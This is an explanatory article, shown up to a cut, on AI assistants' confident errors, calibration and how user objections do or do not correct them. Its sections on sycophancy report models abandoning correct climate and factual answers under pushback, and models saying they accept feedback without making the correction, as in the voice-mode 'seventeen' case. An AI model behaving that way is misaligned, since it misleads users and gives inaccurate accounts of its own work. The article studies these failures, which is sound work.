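# Correcting deployed AI assistants that repeat confident errors

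## What is a confident error, and which parts of an assistant can be corrected?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. Each of these runs on a large language model, a program that a company trains on a huge amount of text until it can continue a passage sensibly, one word or part of a word at a time. People ask assistants about medicines, tax, school admissions and much else, and often get a sound answer.

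Some of an assistant's answers are false, and these can read exactly like the true ones. Because one model serves millions of people, an error it gives one person may well recur for others who ask the same thing. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, describes a related hazard called "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders that rely on the same algorithm are more likely to fail together. A human adviser who has a benefit rate wrong misleads only the people they advise, and a colleague can correct the adviser in a sentence. An assistant's error may be in any of several places, and correcting one may leave the others unchanged.

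### Confident errors, hedged mistakes and hallucinations

A confident error is a false statement that an assistant makes without any signal of doubt, or with more certainty than its record warrants. Suppose a weekly allowance rose from £80 to £84 in April (both figures are invented). An assistant that still says "The allowance is £80 a week" is making a confident error. If it says "I think it is about £80, but rates change in April, so check the official page", it is making a hedged mistake, because the number is still wrong but the reader has a reason to look it up. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by their harm. A model that is wrong may still be useful if its confidence is low, but it can do active damage if its confidence is high.

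An outdated answer was once true. An assistant can correctly give £80 as last year's benefit rate, but giving it as today's rate is a confident error caused by old information, which can be corrected with newer information. A deliberate falsehood requires someone who intends the false statement. For example, a novelist may ask for a scene with a made-up allowance, or a dishonest shop may instruct its chatbot to quote a wrong price. In both cases the system has done what someone wanted, so the instruction needs to change. Whether a model could ever lie on its own account is disputed, but a wrong benefit rate is no reason to think it has.

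The popular word for much of this is hallucination, a plausible but false statement that the model generates without support from its sources. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes researchers asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral thesis of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. It gave three different titles, all wrong, and when they asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates. Hallucination and confident error overlap but are not the same. An assistant that copies an outdated figure of £80 from an old web page makes a confident error without hallucinating. NIST prefers the term "confabulation" and records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine, although "confabulation" also comes from psychiatry.

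### Calibration

It takes a record of many answers to show that an assistant is too sure of itself. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions and marks each answer "80% sure". If eight are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, and it is well calibrated. If only five are right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If all ten are right, it is underconfident by 20. Real tests use hundreds of answers, because ten are too few to rule out luck. The well-calibrated assistant still got two answers wrong, but its stated confidence gives the user a fair idea of how much checking the answers need.

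Assistants seldom state their confidence as a percentage in everyday use, so researchers ask them to. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to do this on questions ranging from science trivia to law-school logic puzzles. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on the hard question sets, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easy ones. In one test, the models used a person's sex and a minimum age to guess the age at which the person would die, and gave the probability that the guess fell within a set margin. At the tightest margin, one year either way, they stated 34.2% on average, while the probability based on official life tables was 9.6%.

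ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to fifteen newer models and scored each answer by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than a system that guessed at random and gave every guess 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of Google's most recent at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best, tended to be underconfident on every type of question. The paper's headline claim that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated has little support, because those two models tie at 0.103.

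A model's confidence can be badly calibrated and still carry information. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. For the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Still, in about 71% of comparisons between a solved problem and an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast, so the forecasts were somewhat useful for deciding what to try first. The result comes from one model and a highly specialized task, and keeping only high forecasts tends to select inflated ones.

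An assistant can also decline to answer, or reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Accuracy scores don't reflect its value. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

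### A test on public services

In February 2026 the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, published *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on government information, a field where false answers cost people money. The researchers used a language model to turn 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, into 22,066 questions with reference answers. They put 7,355 of these questions to each of seven models and 500 to each of four ChatGPT models.

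The models almost never declined to answer. Without sample answers to imitate, they abstained between 0% and 1.37% of the time. The automatic detector mistook about 0.67% of proper answers for refusals, so most of those rates are hard to distinguish from zero. The models' reluctance to abstain probably has more to do with training and testing that reward guessing than with a lack of courage, though the Open Data Institute described AI as "not brave enough" to admit ignorance.

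Most answers agreed well with the official text. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its average was 0.81, so a minority did very badly. The errors listed by the Open Data Institute include an answer from Llama 3.1 8B that a court order is essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, and one from Qwen3-32B that a pregnant woman could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* covers the study alongside the second International AI Safety Report, published the same month, which warned that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook the signs of error.

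Majithia and colleagues counted an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, so their figures show that the models rarely declined, but not that they never hedged. They also left web search for later work, although many deployed assistants use it. Their test therefore mainly covers what the models produce unaided, which is only one part of an assistant.

### The layers of an assistant

An AI assistant consists of a model and several bodies of text that the product gives it. The model's weights are numbers set during training, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. Whatever the model produces without looking anything up comes from these weights. It produces a figure such as an £80 allowance from a vast set of numbers that it also uses for other answers, so nobody can open the file and correct that figure as they would in a spreadsheet.

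Everything else is context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The system prompt comes first and contains standing instructions for every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, divides such instructions by author. OpenAI alone writes the "system" messages, while a business or charity that builds on the model writes "developer" messages. (Such a body is commonly called an operator, which leaves "developer" for the company that trains the model.) Users may not know that either kind of message exists. Retrieval then adds documents or web pages that the product fetches when the user asks a question. Some assistants also save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. The conversation so far, including the assistant's own replies, comes last. When it grows too long for the model, ChatGPT cuts part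 of it, and the user may not know which part.

The sentence "The allowance is £80 a week" could start in any of these layers:

- **Weights.** The training text ended before April, or the figure was so rare in it that the model filled the gap with a plausible number.
- **System prompt.** A charity pasted a table of rates into its chatbot's instructions last year and forgot about it.
- **Retrieved pages.** The search brought back an old blog post.
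- **Saved notes.** A note from last winter reads "user receives £80 a week".
- **Conversation.** The user began with "I get £80 a week, what is that a year?", and the assistant multiplied by 52 and carried on from there.

The layers also interact. For example, a search may return the right page, but the model may still take the wrong figure from it, in which case the page doesn't need correcting.

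These cases look alike to a user, who can narrow them down by asking again in a new conversation, then with saved notes off, then with search on or off. The results are weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same question, as Kalai's three birthdays show. For example, the £80 figure may be missing from the second answer but appear again in the fifth.

### How far a correction reaches

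| Where the correction goes | Who can make it | Whose answers it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user | That conversation |
| Saved notes | The user | That user's later conversations |
| System prompt | The operator, or the developer in its own products | Everyone who uses that product |
| Retrieved pages | The publisher of the page | Anyone whose assistant fetches it, in any product |
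| Weights | The developer | Every product that runs on the corrected version |

A correction that reaches more products is not necessarily more certain to work. A publisher who corrects a page may improve answers from several competing assistants at once, but only for questions that trigger a search and only if the search finds the new copy. An operator can make a narrower but more dependable correction by restricting its own product to official sources. The Open Data Institute notes that chatbots do not reliably prioritize such sources unless somebody configures them to. A change to the weights reaches furthest, but it arrives with a new version of the model, and products that stay on the old version keep the old answer. Where the developer has released the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama, an operator can alter its own copy, but this corrects only that operator's product.

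Layers also differ in rank. Under OpenAI's rules, an operator's instruction outranks a user's, and text from a web page has no authority as an instruction. This ranking only determines whose instructions the assistant should follow, so it can't be used to decide which figure is true. The figure of £84 may appear only on a web page.

The person most affected by an error may have the least access to the system that produced it. Someone whom an assistant falsely describes as bankrupt can object in a chat, but that doesn't change what the assistant tells other people. If the claim came from a published page, they can ask the publisher to correct it. If it came from the model's weights alone, there may be no page to correct, and they have to persuade the developer or the operator to act.

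The same separation explains why one user's objection normally doesn't change anyone else's answers. When a user types "That's wrong, it went up to £84 in April", the product adds the message to that user's conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The next reply may well give £84. If a second user asks about the allowance a minute later, the model has the same weights and a context without the objection, so it is as likely to answer £80 as it was before.

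It makes sense to build assistants this way because if any user's correction changed the answers for everybody, users' mistakes and pranksters' inventions would too. The drawback is that a sound objection reaches other people only if someone carries it to another layer, as when the charity reads the complaint and updates its table, or the developer collects the exchange and uses it to train the next version.

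## What happens when a user tells the assistant it is wrong?

When a user objects that the weekly allowance is now £84 rather than £80, the model receives the objection along with the question and its first answer. It then calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the reply is complete.

The model draws its first answer from P(answer | question), the probability of each possible answer given the question. It draws its second from P(answer | question, first answer, objection). The weights are the same both times, so any difference between the replies comes from the added text or from chance in picking the words. For example, using invented figures, the probability of "£80" might fall from 70% to 5% after the objection, while that of "£84" rises from 20% to 90%. The old figure is still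 possible, and later replies may return to it because the first answer stays in the context. If the conversation grows so long that the product cuts the objection, the old probabilities may return.

How far the odds shift depends partly on what the objection contains. A user who says "That's wrong" gives neither the location of the error nor the right answer. This is enough for a yes-or-no question, which has only one other answer, but for a weekly rate it rules out only one figure. If the user says "The weekly rate is wrong", the model knows where the error is and only has to find the right figure, though its weights may not contain it. If the user says "The weekly rate is wrong, it's £84", the model has to copy that figure and redo whatever depended on the old one, such as the yearly total.

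### How much each kind of objection helps

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured this by planting errors in good answers from OpenAI's o3 model. The answers responded to 500 difficult requests from real users, including software problems, mathematics and logic puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash wrote four wrong versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by making small changes. It reversed a cause and its effect, deleted an essential detail, swapped a name or number for a plausible wrong one, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and so deletes every account. Human annotators checked 64 of these wrong answers and confirmed the error in 92.2%.

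Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the users' short, casual objections. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every wrong answer, once with an objection and once with only a general request to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the correct fix and graded whether each revision had made it.

Compared with a general request, an objection that included the right answer raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. The smaller model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9% according to the paper's text, although its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The smaller model gained more percentage points, but it also had more errors left to fix, and the objection removed between 61% and 68% of the remaining errors in both models. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved only from 48.5% to 54.7% in a trial on about 400 answers, so a weak starting point doesn't guarantee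 a large gain.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried the less informative objections, on 100 questions for each kind of error. Their summary gives these repair rates:

| What the model received | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Which part is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Which part is wrong, and the right answer | 95.6% | 80.8% |

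In both models, a bare "wrong" produced about a third of the gain that came from supplying the answer. The appendix gives a closer comparison for the larger model because it compares each weaker objection with the general request on the same questions. The general request repaired 81.7% of answers, "wrong" repaired 84.9%, and naming the faulty part repaired 90.9%. Naming the part adds 6.3 points in the summary and 9.2 in the appendix, but a bare "wrong" adds only a little over 3 in both.

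For one kind of planted error, a reversed cause and effect, the repair rate fell from 84.8% to 79.6% when the assistant was told only that it was "wrong". On about 100 questions, that is a difference of about five answers, which may be chance. It may also be that a model that isn't told where the error is changes something correct, and misses the reversed cause because the sentence still reads well.

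The answers in these tests were easy to repair. The general request alone led the larger model to fix most of the errors, probably because each answer was sound except for one small change that another model had made. When an assistant makes its own error, the gap in its knowledge that caused the error may also keep it from finding the correction.

### Objections from real users

For a more realistic test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took complaints from ShareLM, a public collection of people's conversations with language models. Some users repeated their question, some pointed out an error with or without giving the correction, and others asked whether the assistant was sure. A model filtered out complaints about personal preference alone, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, and kept 47.9% of the complaints. On 1,000 of these cases, the larger model's success rate rose from 70%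 without the complaint to 89% with it, and the smaller model's rose from 26% to 53%.

The gains are larger than those for the planted errors in one model and smaller in the other, but they are less certain evidence that errors were corrected. These conversations had no list of right answers, so the grader checked only whether the revision did what the user had asked. If the assistant accepted a mistaken correction, that counted as a success. The comparison also favours revisions written with the user's complaint, because a revision written without it could address the complaint only if the assistant found the same fault independently.

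Human checks support the grading of planted errors much better than the grading of real complaints. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. These figures seem to compare the AI grader's labels with human ones, so a person would often have disagreed with the grader about whether a real complaint had been resolved. The increases from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53% are therefore suggestive at most.

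### AI judges that miss the repair

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, because human comparison is slow. Don-Yehiya and colleagues again used Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time without giving it the correct fix, to compare revisions made with and without feedback. For the larger model's revisions of planted errors, the judge picked the version made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the version made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. The versions made with feedback nevertheless contained more repairs.

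The judge can reasonably prefer the version without feedback if both versions fixed the error and that one reads better. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the error. The judge picked the repaired answer in 54.6% of 205 such cases for the larger model and 80.9% of 574 for the smaller one. With real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%, but these figures rely on the doubtful labels, and some of the "repaired" answers may not have been better.

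When an original answer and its corrupted copy differed only in the planted errors, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It was less accurate when the two answers also differed in style and structure, and revisions made without feedback contained more such changes. It was also less accurate on errors that are hard for models to find. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it picked the right one in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the same error without feedback, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

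This matters to anyone deciding whether to collect users' objections. In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an automatic scorer and found that answers regenerated with users' feedback scored worse than answers regenerated from scratch. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute that finding to the scoring. Their results make this plausible but don't prove it, since they didn't rescore the earlier study's answers. They also suggest that AI judges miss the repairs because users supply information that the model's weights lack. If so, an AI judge is most likely to miss the value of the objections that add the most information.

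### Where good feedback still falls short

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and reported a less encouraging result. A model attempted a problem, and if it failed, a second model with access to the correct answer explained what had gone wrong. The first model then tried again with the question, all its earlier attempts and all the feedback in its context. This continued until the answer was right or ten rounds had passed.

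The least informative feedback was "The answer is wrong!" A better kind was the model's own analysis of its attempt, given the correct answer. The best kind came from GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution. For example, if a model subtracted a second loss of golf balls from the starting number, the feedback identified the number it should have subtracted from. The researchers masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the feedback.

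They tested five models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and three of Meta's Llama models) on nine sets of questions. These included competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), graduate-level science (GPQA), two broad collections of exam questions, and multiplication of five-digit numbers. For each set, they estimated a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received.

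Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then more slowly, and generally levelled off below the ceiling. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. The Claude models came close to perfect accuracy on ordinary multiplication. In a variant that applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to ordinary numbers, no model exceeded 20%, although worse feedback also lowered the ceiling there.

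Better feedback helped a great deal. With the best kind, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, which were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than its scores with "The answer is wrong!" AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is eight problems. Any harm from feedback also can't be measured from these scores, because the experiment dropped each problem once the model solved it, so accuracy could not fall.

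To find out why some answers stayed wrong, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the errors that remained in the two Claude versions. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of them, depending on the set, to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model hadn't used it. Most of the others came from poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. However, the label doesn't explain why the model failed to use the feedback, since it covers both a model that repeats its old answer and one that attempts the correction but can't do the mathematics.

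Several obvious explanations found little support:

- **The layout of the conversation.** Presenting the history as a dialogue rather than one long prompt made only a marginal difference.
- **The length of the reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were not clearly more likely to stay wrong.
- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3 showed no consistent pattern between its accuracy on PopQA and the popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views. The researchers tested this on one model.
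- **Unusually stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the difficulty did not lie mainly in the questions themselves.

Making the models vary their answers helped somewhat. More randomness alone did little, because it mostly produced new wrong answers. Results improved when the researchers also had the model generate 25 answers and discarded any it had already tried, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, where a model could work through the options one by one, the models often repeated one or two choices that they had already been told were wrong.

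The factor that did predict failure was confidence, measured by the consistency of a model's answers rather than the percentage it states. The researchers generated 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69. Feedback corrected almost none of the initial errors where entropy was low, and between 40% and 80% where it was high. Confident errors in this sense are therefore harder to correct, though this is partly true almost by definition, because the prompt already contained the feedback, and a model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times is unlikely to change it on the next try.

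Jiang and colleagues asked the models whether they understood the feedback and would update their view of the problem. More than 95% of the replies were yes, but the models often then failed to make the correction. A user who reads "You're right, thank you for pointing that out" should still check whether the figure has changed.

### Why the two results are compatible

The experiments differ most in what the objection contained. The best feedback from Don-Yehiya and colleagues included the correction, so a model only had to put it in the right place. Jiang and colleagues withheld the final answer, so a model still had to solve the problem. An assistant may easily replace £80 with £84 when a user gives it the new rate, but fail to finish a difficult proof even after a good explanation of its mistake.

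The errors differed too. A planted error is added to an otherwise correct answer, and the model revising it may never have made that mistake itself. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, the models made the errors themselves. Each further round keeps only the problems that earlier feedback didn't solve, which selects for the cases where an objection is least likely to work.

The two papers' measures also make their results look further apart than they are. One measures improvement over no feedback, while the other measures how far results fall short of a ceiling. In both, feedback helped but some errors remained. Even with the fix written out, the larger model in the 2026 experiment left 4.4% of the planted errors in place, and the smaller one about a fifth. Jiang and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may fall short by a different amount.

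So a user who knows the right answer should state it, preferably with a source, and a user who doesn't should at least name the part that looks wrong. Stating the right answer is the most effective objection, but users who can do that need the correction least. It can still save them work if the assistant then updates the rest of a long calculation or letter to match. An assistant may accept a mistaken correction just as readily, so the result depends on whether the user is right.

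### Asking for a recheck without new information

People who don't know the right answer often ask the assistant to check its work. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model reviews its own answer without outside help. The model writes out a critique or a second line of reasoning before it answers again. This can expose an arithmetic error, but it adds no new facts to the context, so it can't supply a benefit rate that isn't in the model's weights.

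An early study, *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet* (Huang et al., 2023), found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Some more optimistic studies had relied on knowing the correct answers. If an experimenter asks for a recheck only when the answer is wrong, the request itself signals the error, and a real user doesn't know the correct answer and so can't give that signal.

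Results from 2025 were mixed. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields and scored their answers against checklists. Most models improved little when they revised their own work over five rounds, but improved a lot when they received guidance. Models built for step-by-step reasoning also struggled, because they kept improving aspects they had already addressed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reported clear gains from revision both with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier with outside sources.

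In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) suggest that the disagreement arises because the benefit depends on whether the model can check its answer against something. Their clearest case is a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average across the models tested, and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

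A second pass helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much less on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, even though the model also wrote a critique of its answer before revising it. Its score rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. The second pass corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. The score rose only because the model started with many more wrong answers than right ones. An assistant that is usually right would lose accuracy at those rates. If it started with 80 right answers out of 100, it would change about 22 of them to wrong answers and correct about 3 of the other 20.

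Gemini 2.5 Pro might not keep the same rates on easier questions, where its right answers are less likely to be lucky guesses. Gemini 3 Pro Preview initially scored 84% on a set of difficult reasoning problems, then changed 4% of all answers from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. The stronger models generally gained less, perhaps because they already do some checking before they answer.

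Revision can also replace good answers for no reason. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when given a chance to revise, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved on that game, so Stav and colleagues treat this result as specific to that model and task.

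The distinction suggests asking the assistant to recheck a sum, a list of requirements or a piece of code, because the conversation already contains the conditions the answer has to meet. To recheck an isolated fact, the assistant needs a search or a document, since it otherwise relies on the same weights that produced the error.

### The letters in "seventeen"

An assistant can recheck an answer and repeat the error even when its own output shows the correct answer. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, describes a video that the content creator Husk posted on 13 September 2026. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter "e" appears in "seventeen". The assistant answered three, spelled out the word, which has four, and repeated that there were three. Husk told it the right number and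 pointed out that it had now spelled out the four letters about five times. It replied "Alright", which sounded like a concession, but when he asked whether it agreed, it said the number was still three.

Husk had made the most informative kind of objection, and the evidence for it was already in the conversation. By then the conversation also contained several statements that the answer was three, which may have made another one more likely. This would be consistent with *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, where models returned to choices that the feedback had ruled out, but a video can't establish the cause. It also can't show how often this happens, because people share the most absurd exchanges and ignore the ones where the assistant counts correctly. One clip therefore can't support Landymore's conclusion that chatbots remain "as prone as ever" to such mistakes.

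The assistant had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to him on social media that the voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more powerful model but had not done so here. The reply was not a company statement, but if it is right, the assistant made a second confident error, about itself. The clip would then be poor evidence about GPT-6 but still good evidence about the product, since people using the voice mode get whichever model the product selects and may have no way to tell which one it is.

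Husk then asked why the voice mode didn't pass the question on when the user objected, and the employee called this a "good point". A product could treat repeated disagreement as a reason to consult a stronger model or run a search. The objection would then bring in a second model or a new source, instead of only giving the same model more text.

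## Can the assistant tell a sound objection from a mistaken one?

ChatGPT's voice mode kept its wrong letter count even after Husk gave it the right one. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a right answer because a user objects. Suppose it correctly gives the weekly allowance as £84, and a user who is looking at last year's letter replies "That's wrong, it's £80". A sound correction could be worded the same way. A model that readily copies a user's figure into its next answer will fix some answers and spoil others, depending on whether the user is right.

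Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. Training affects how strong this tendency is. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs after they were retrained to sound warmer.

### Two rates and a formula

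Whether objections help depends on two rates. The repair rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that become right after an objection. The false reversal rate, f, is the share of right answers that become wrong after one. If an assistant starts with accuracy A and users challenge every answer, its new accuracy is

A′ = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c

The first term is the share of answers that start right and stay right, and the second is the share that start wrong and are corrected after an objection. Suppose a hypothetical assistant has A = 0.9, c = 0.6 and f = 0.1. Out of 100 answers, 90 start right, and the assistant abandons 9 of them after objections. The other 10 start wrong, and it corrects 6. Accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.87, even though the assistant is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, because it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

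The gains and losses balance when A = c/(c + f), which is about 0.86 for this assistant. Challenging everything helps below that accuracy and does harm above it. A more accurate assistant therefore needs a lower false reversal rate for this to help. With c still at 0.6, f has to stay below about 0.067 at 90% accuracy and about 0.006 at 99%.

Real users don't challenge everything. If they challenge a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, the formula becomes

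A′ = A − A·r·f + (1 − A)·w·c

If users challenge half of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, their objections repair 30 out of 1,000 answers and spoil about 2, so accuracy rises to about 0.928. The assistant's two rates are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from which answers users dispute.

Users may object without much regard to whether the assistant is right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's position, and used a language model to judge whether the assistant's own position was correct. When the assistant had challenged them, real users pushed back 19.3% of the time if it was right and 23.8% of the time if it was wrong. When it had endorsed their position, the figures were 7.2% and 12.2%. Whether the assistant disagreed with users affected how often they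 pushed back more than whether it was correct.

With 19.3% and 23.8% in the formula, the invented assistant's accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.897. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled 150 of the challenges. By its labels, users pushed back on 14% of the correct challenges and 27% of the incorrect ones, which would raise accuracy to 0.904. Under either judge's labels, the objections barely change accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, and the two judges agreed only moderately. A dispute over a user's own position also differs from a plain question about a benefit rate, where people may object less often because they have no view on the answer.

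The same work gives a reason to distrust tests in which a program plays the user. The simulated user, called Luna, pushed back on 48.8% of the assistant's incorrect challenges and only 21.1% of its correct ones. It sometimes disputed an assistant that had agreed with it. In 10 of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the claim it was supposed to be making, which no real user did. An assistant that accepts every correction would look better with Luna than with real users.

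### Climate facts under challenge

On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London released a report on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference. They tested up to 33 models, 15 of them in an experiment on disagreement. A Russian-language article on the technology site iXBT, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*, describes the set-up. The researchers asked the models to assess common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Introducing the user as a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic did not by itself affect accuracy.

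They then disputed the models' correct answers. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the challenges moved from simple disagreement to claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. All 15 models abandoned some correct answers. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Most answers that changed did so at the first objection, which was as mild as "I don't think that's right".

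Press reports differ on one figure. The account Global Issues carried says that roughly eight in ten *of the answers that changed* did so at the first sign of disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models moved away from correct facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed, and the sentence it quotes from the report is ambiguous. The fall in accuracy supports the Global Issues version. If eight in ten correct answers had changed at the first objection, accuracy would have dropped by around 70 points, about twice the measured drop.

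These figures give a rough value of f. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* gives an accuracy of around 90% on straightforward climate questions. If the experiment on disagreement started near that level, the models lost roughly 30% of their right answers at the first objection, three times the rate in the invented example, and between 34% and 39% over the whole exchange.

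The experiment can't measure c, because every objection in it was mistaken. A program that ignored all objections would have scored perfectly, but it would also have ignored a user who was right about the new allowance. So a model that lost fewer points than another may be better at recognising a bad objection, or it may only be less likely to change its answer. The training text also contains a great deal of evidence about climate change, and a user who contradicts the textbook on it is nearly always wrong. The results are therefore a poor guide to how models handle objections about recent or local facts, where the user may know more than the model.

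### Fifty repetitions of a false claim

In a University of Arizona experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues tested the effect of persistence on older models. They wrote 100 false statements and repeated them to seven models, up to 50 times within one conversation. One statement, according to Financial Express, was "a square has five sides"; others concerned much more obscure subjects. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, to DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025.

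GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 false statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. In 34 of the 100 sequences, it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again. Under plain repetition, GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements in 12.3% of its replies, compared with under 1% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about four replies in 5,000.

Digital Trends reports that one model, DeepSeek-R1, affirmed false claims 1% of the time when researchers repeated them and 22.2% of the time when they argued with it, although its frequent sarcasm made some replies hard to classify. The models were also more likely to affirm false claims about subjects with little information online. A claim based on an out-of-date benefit rate is more like those than like the claim that a square has five sides.

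Rodriguez and colleagues then took the replies in which a model had affirmed a falsehood and showed them to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors, GPT-3.5 corrected 32%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four. This suggests that the earlier conversation had kept several of the models from correcting themselves, and that asking again in a new one can help. But this test has the opposite weakness to the climate experiment. All the replies were wrong, so a model that rejected everything it was shown would have scored 100%.

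The two experiments also don't show that models have become easier to sway since 2025, because their methods and subjects differed. The Arizona researchers mostly repeated claims, some of them absurd, while the climate researchers contradicted an answer the model had just given, on a subject where the false view is common in the training text.

### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

To test whether a model can tell a sound objection from a mistaken one, an experimenter has to raise the same objection to both right and wrong answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did this with a small Qwen model and a small Llama model, using objections that were simple, emotional, social (an appeal to what other people think) or authoritative. Because the objections were the same in both cases, the model could not tell from their wording whether its answer had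 been right.

Both models did badly, giving up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers and correcting only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. According to the paper, the two rates aren't exact opposites, because a model can switch to any of several wrong answers but only one right one. The user still ends up worse off in most cases.

The formula gives the initial accuracy above which such a challenge does more harm than good. The table also includes the recheck from the previous section, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its own answers to expert exam questions without a user objecting.

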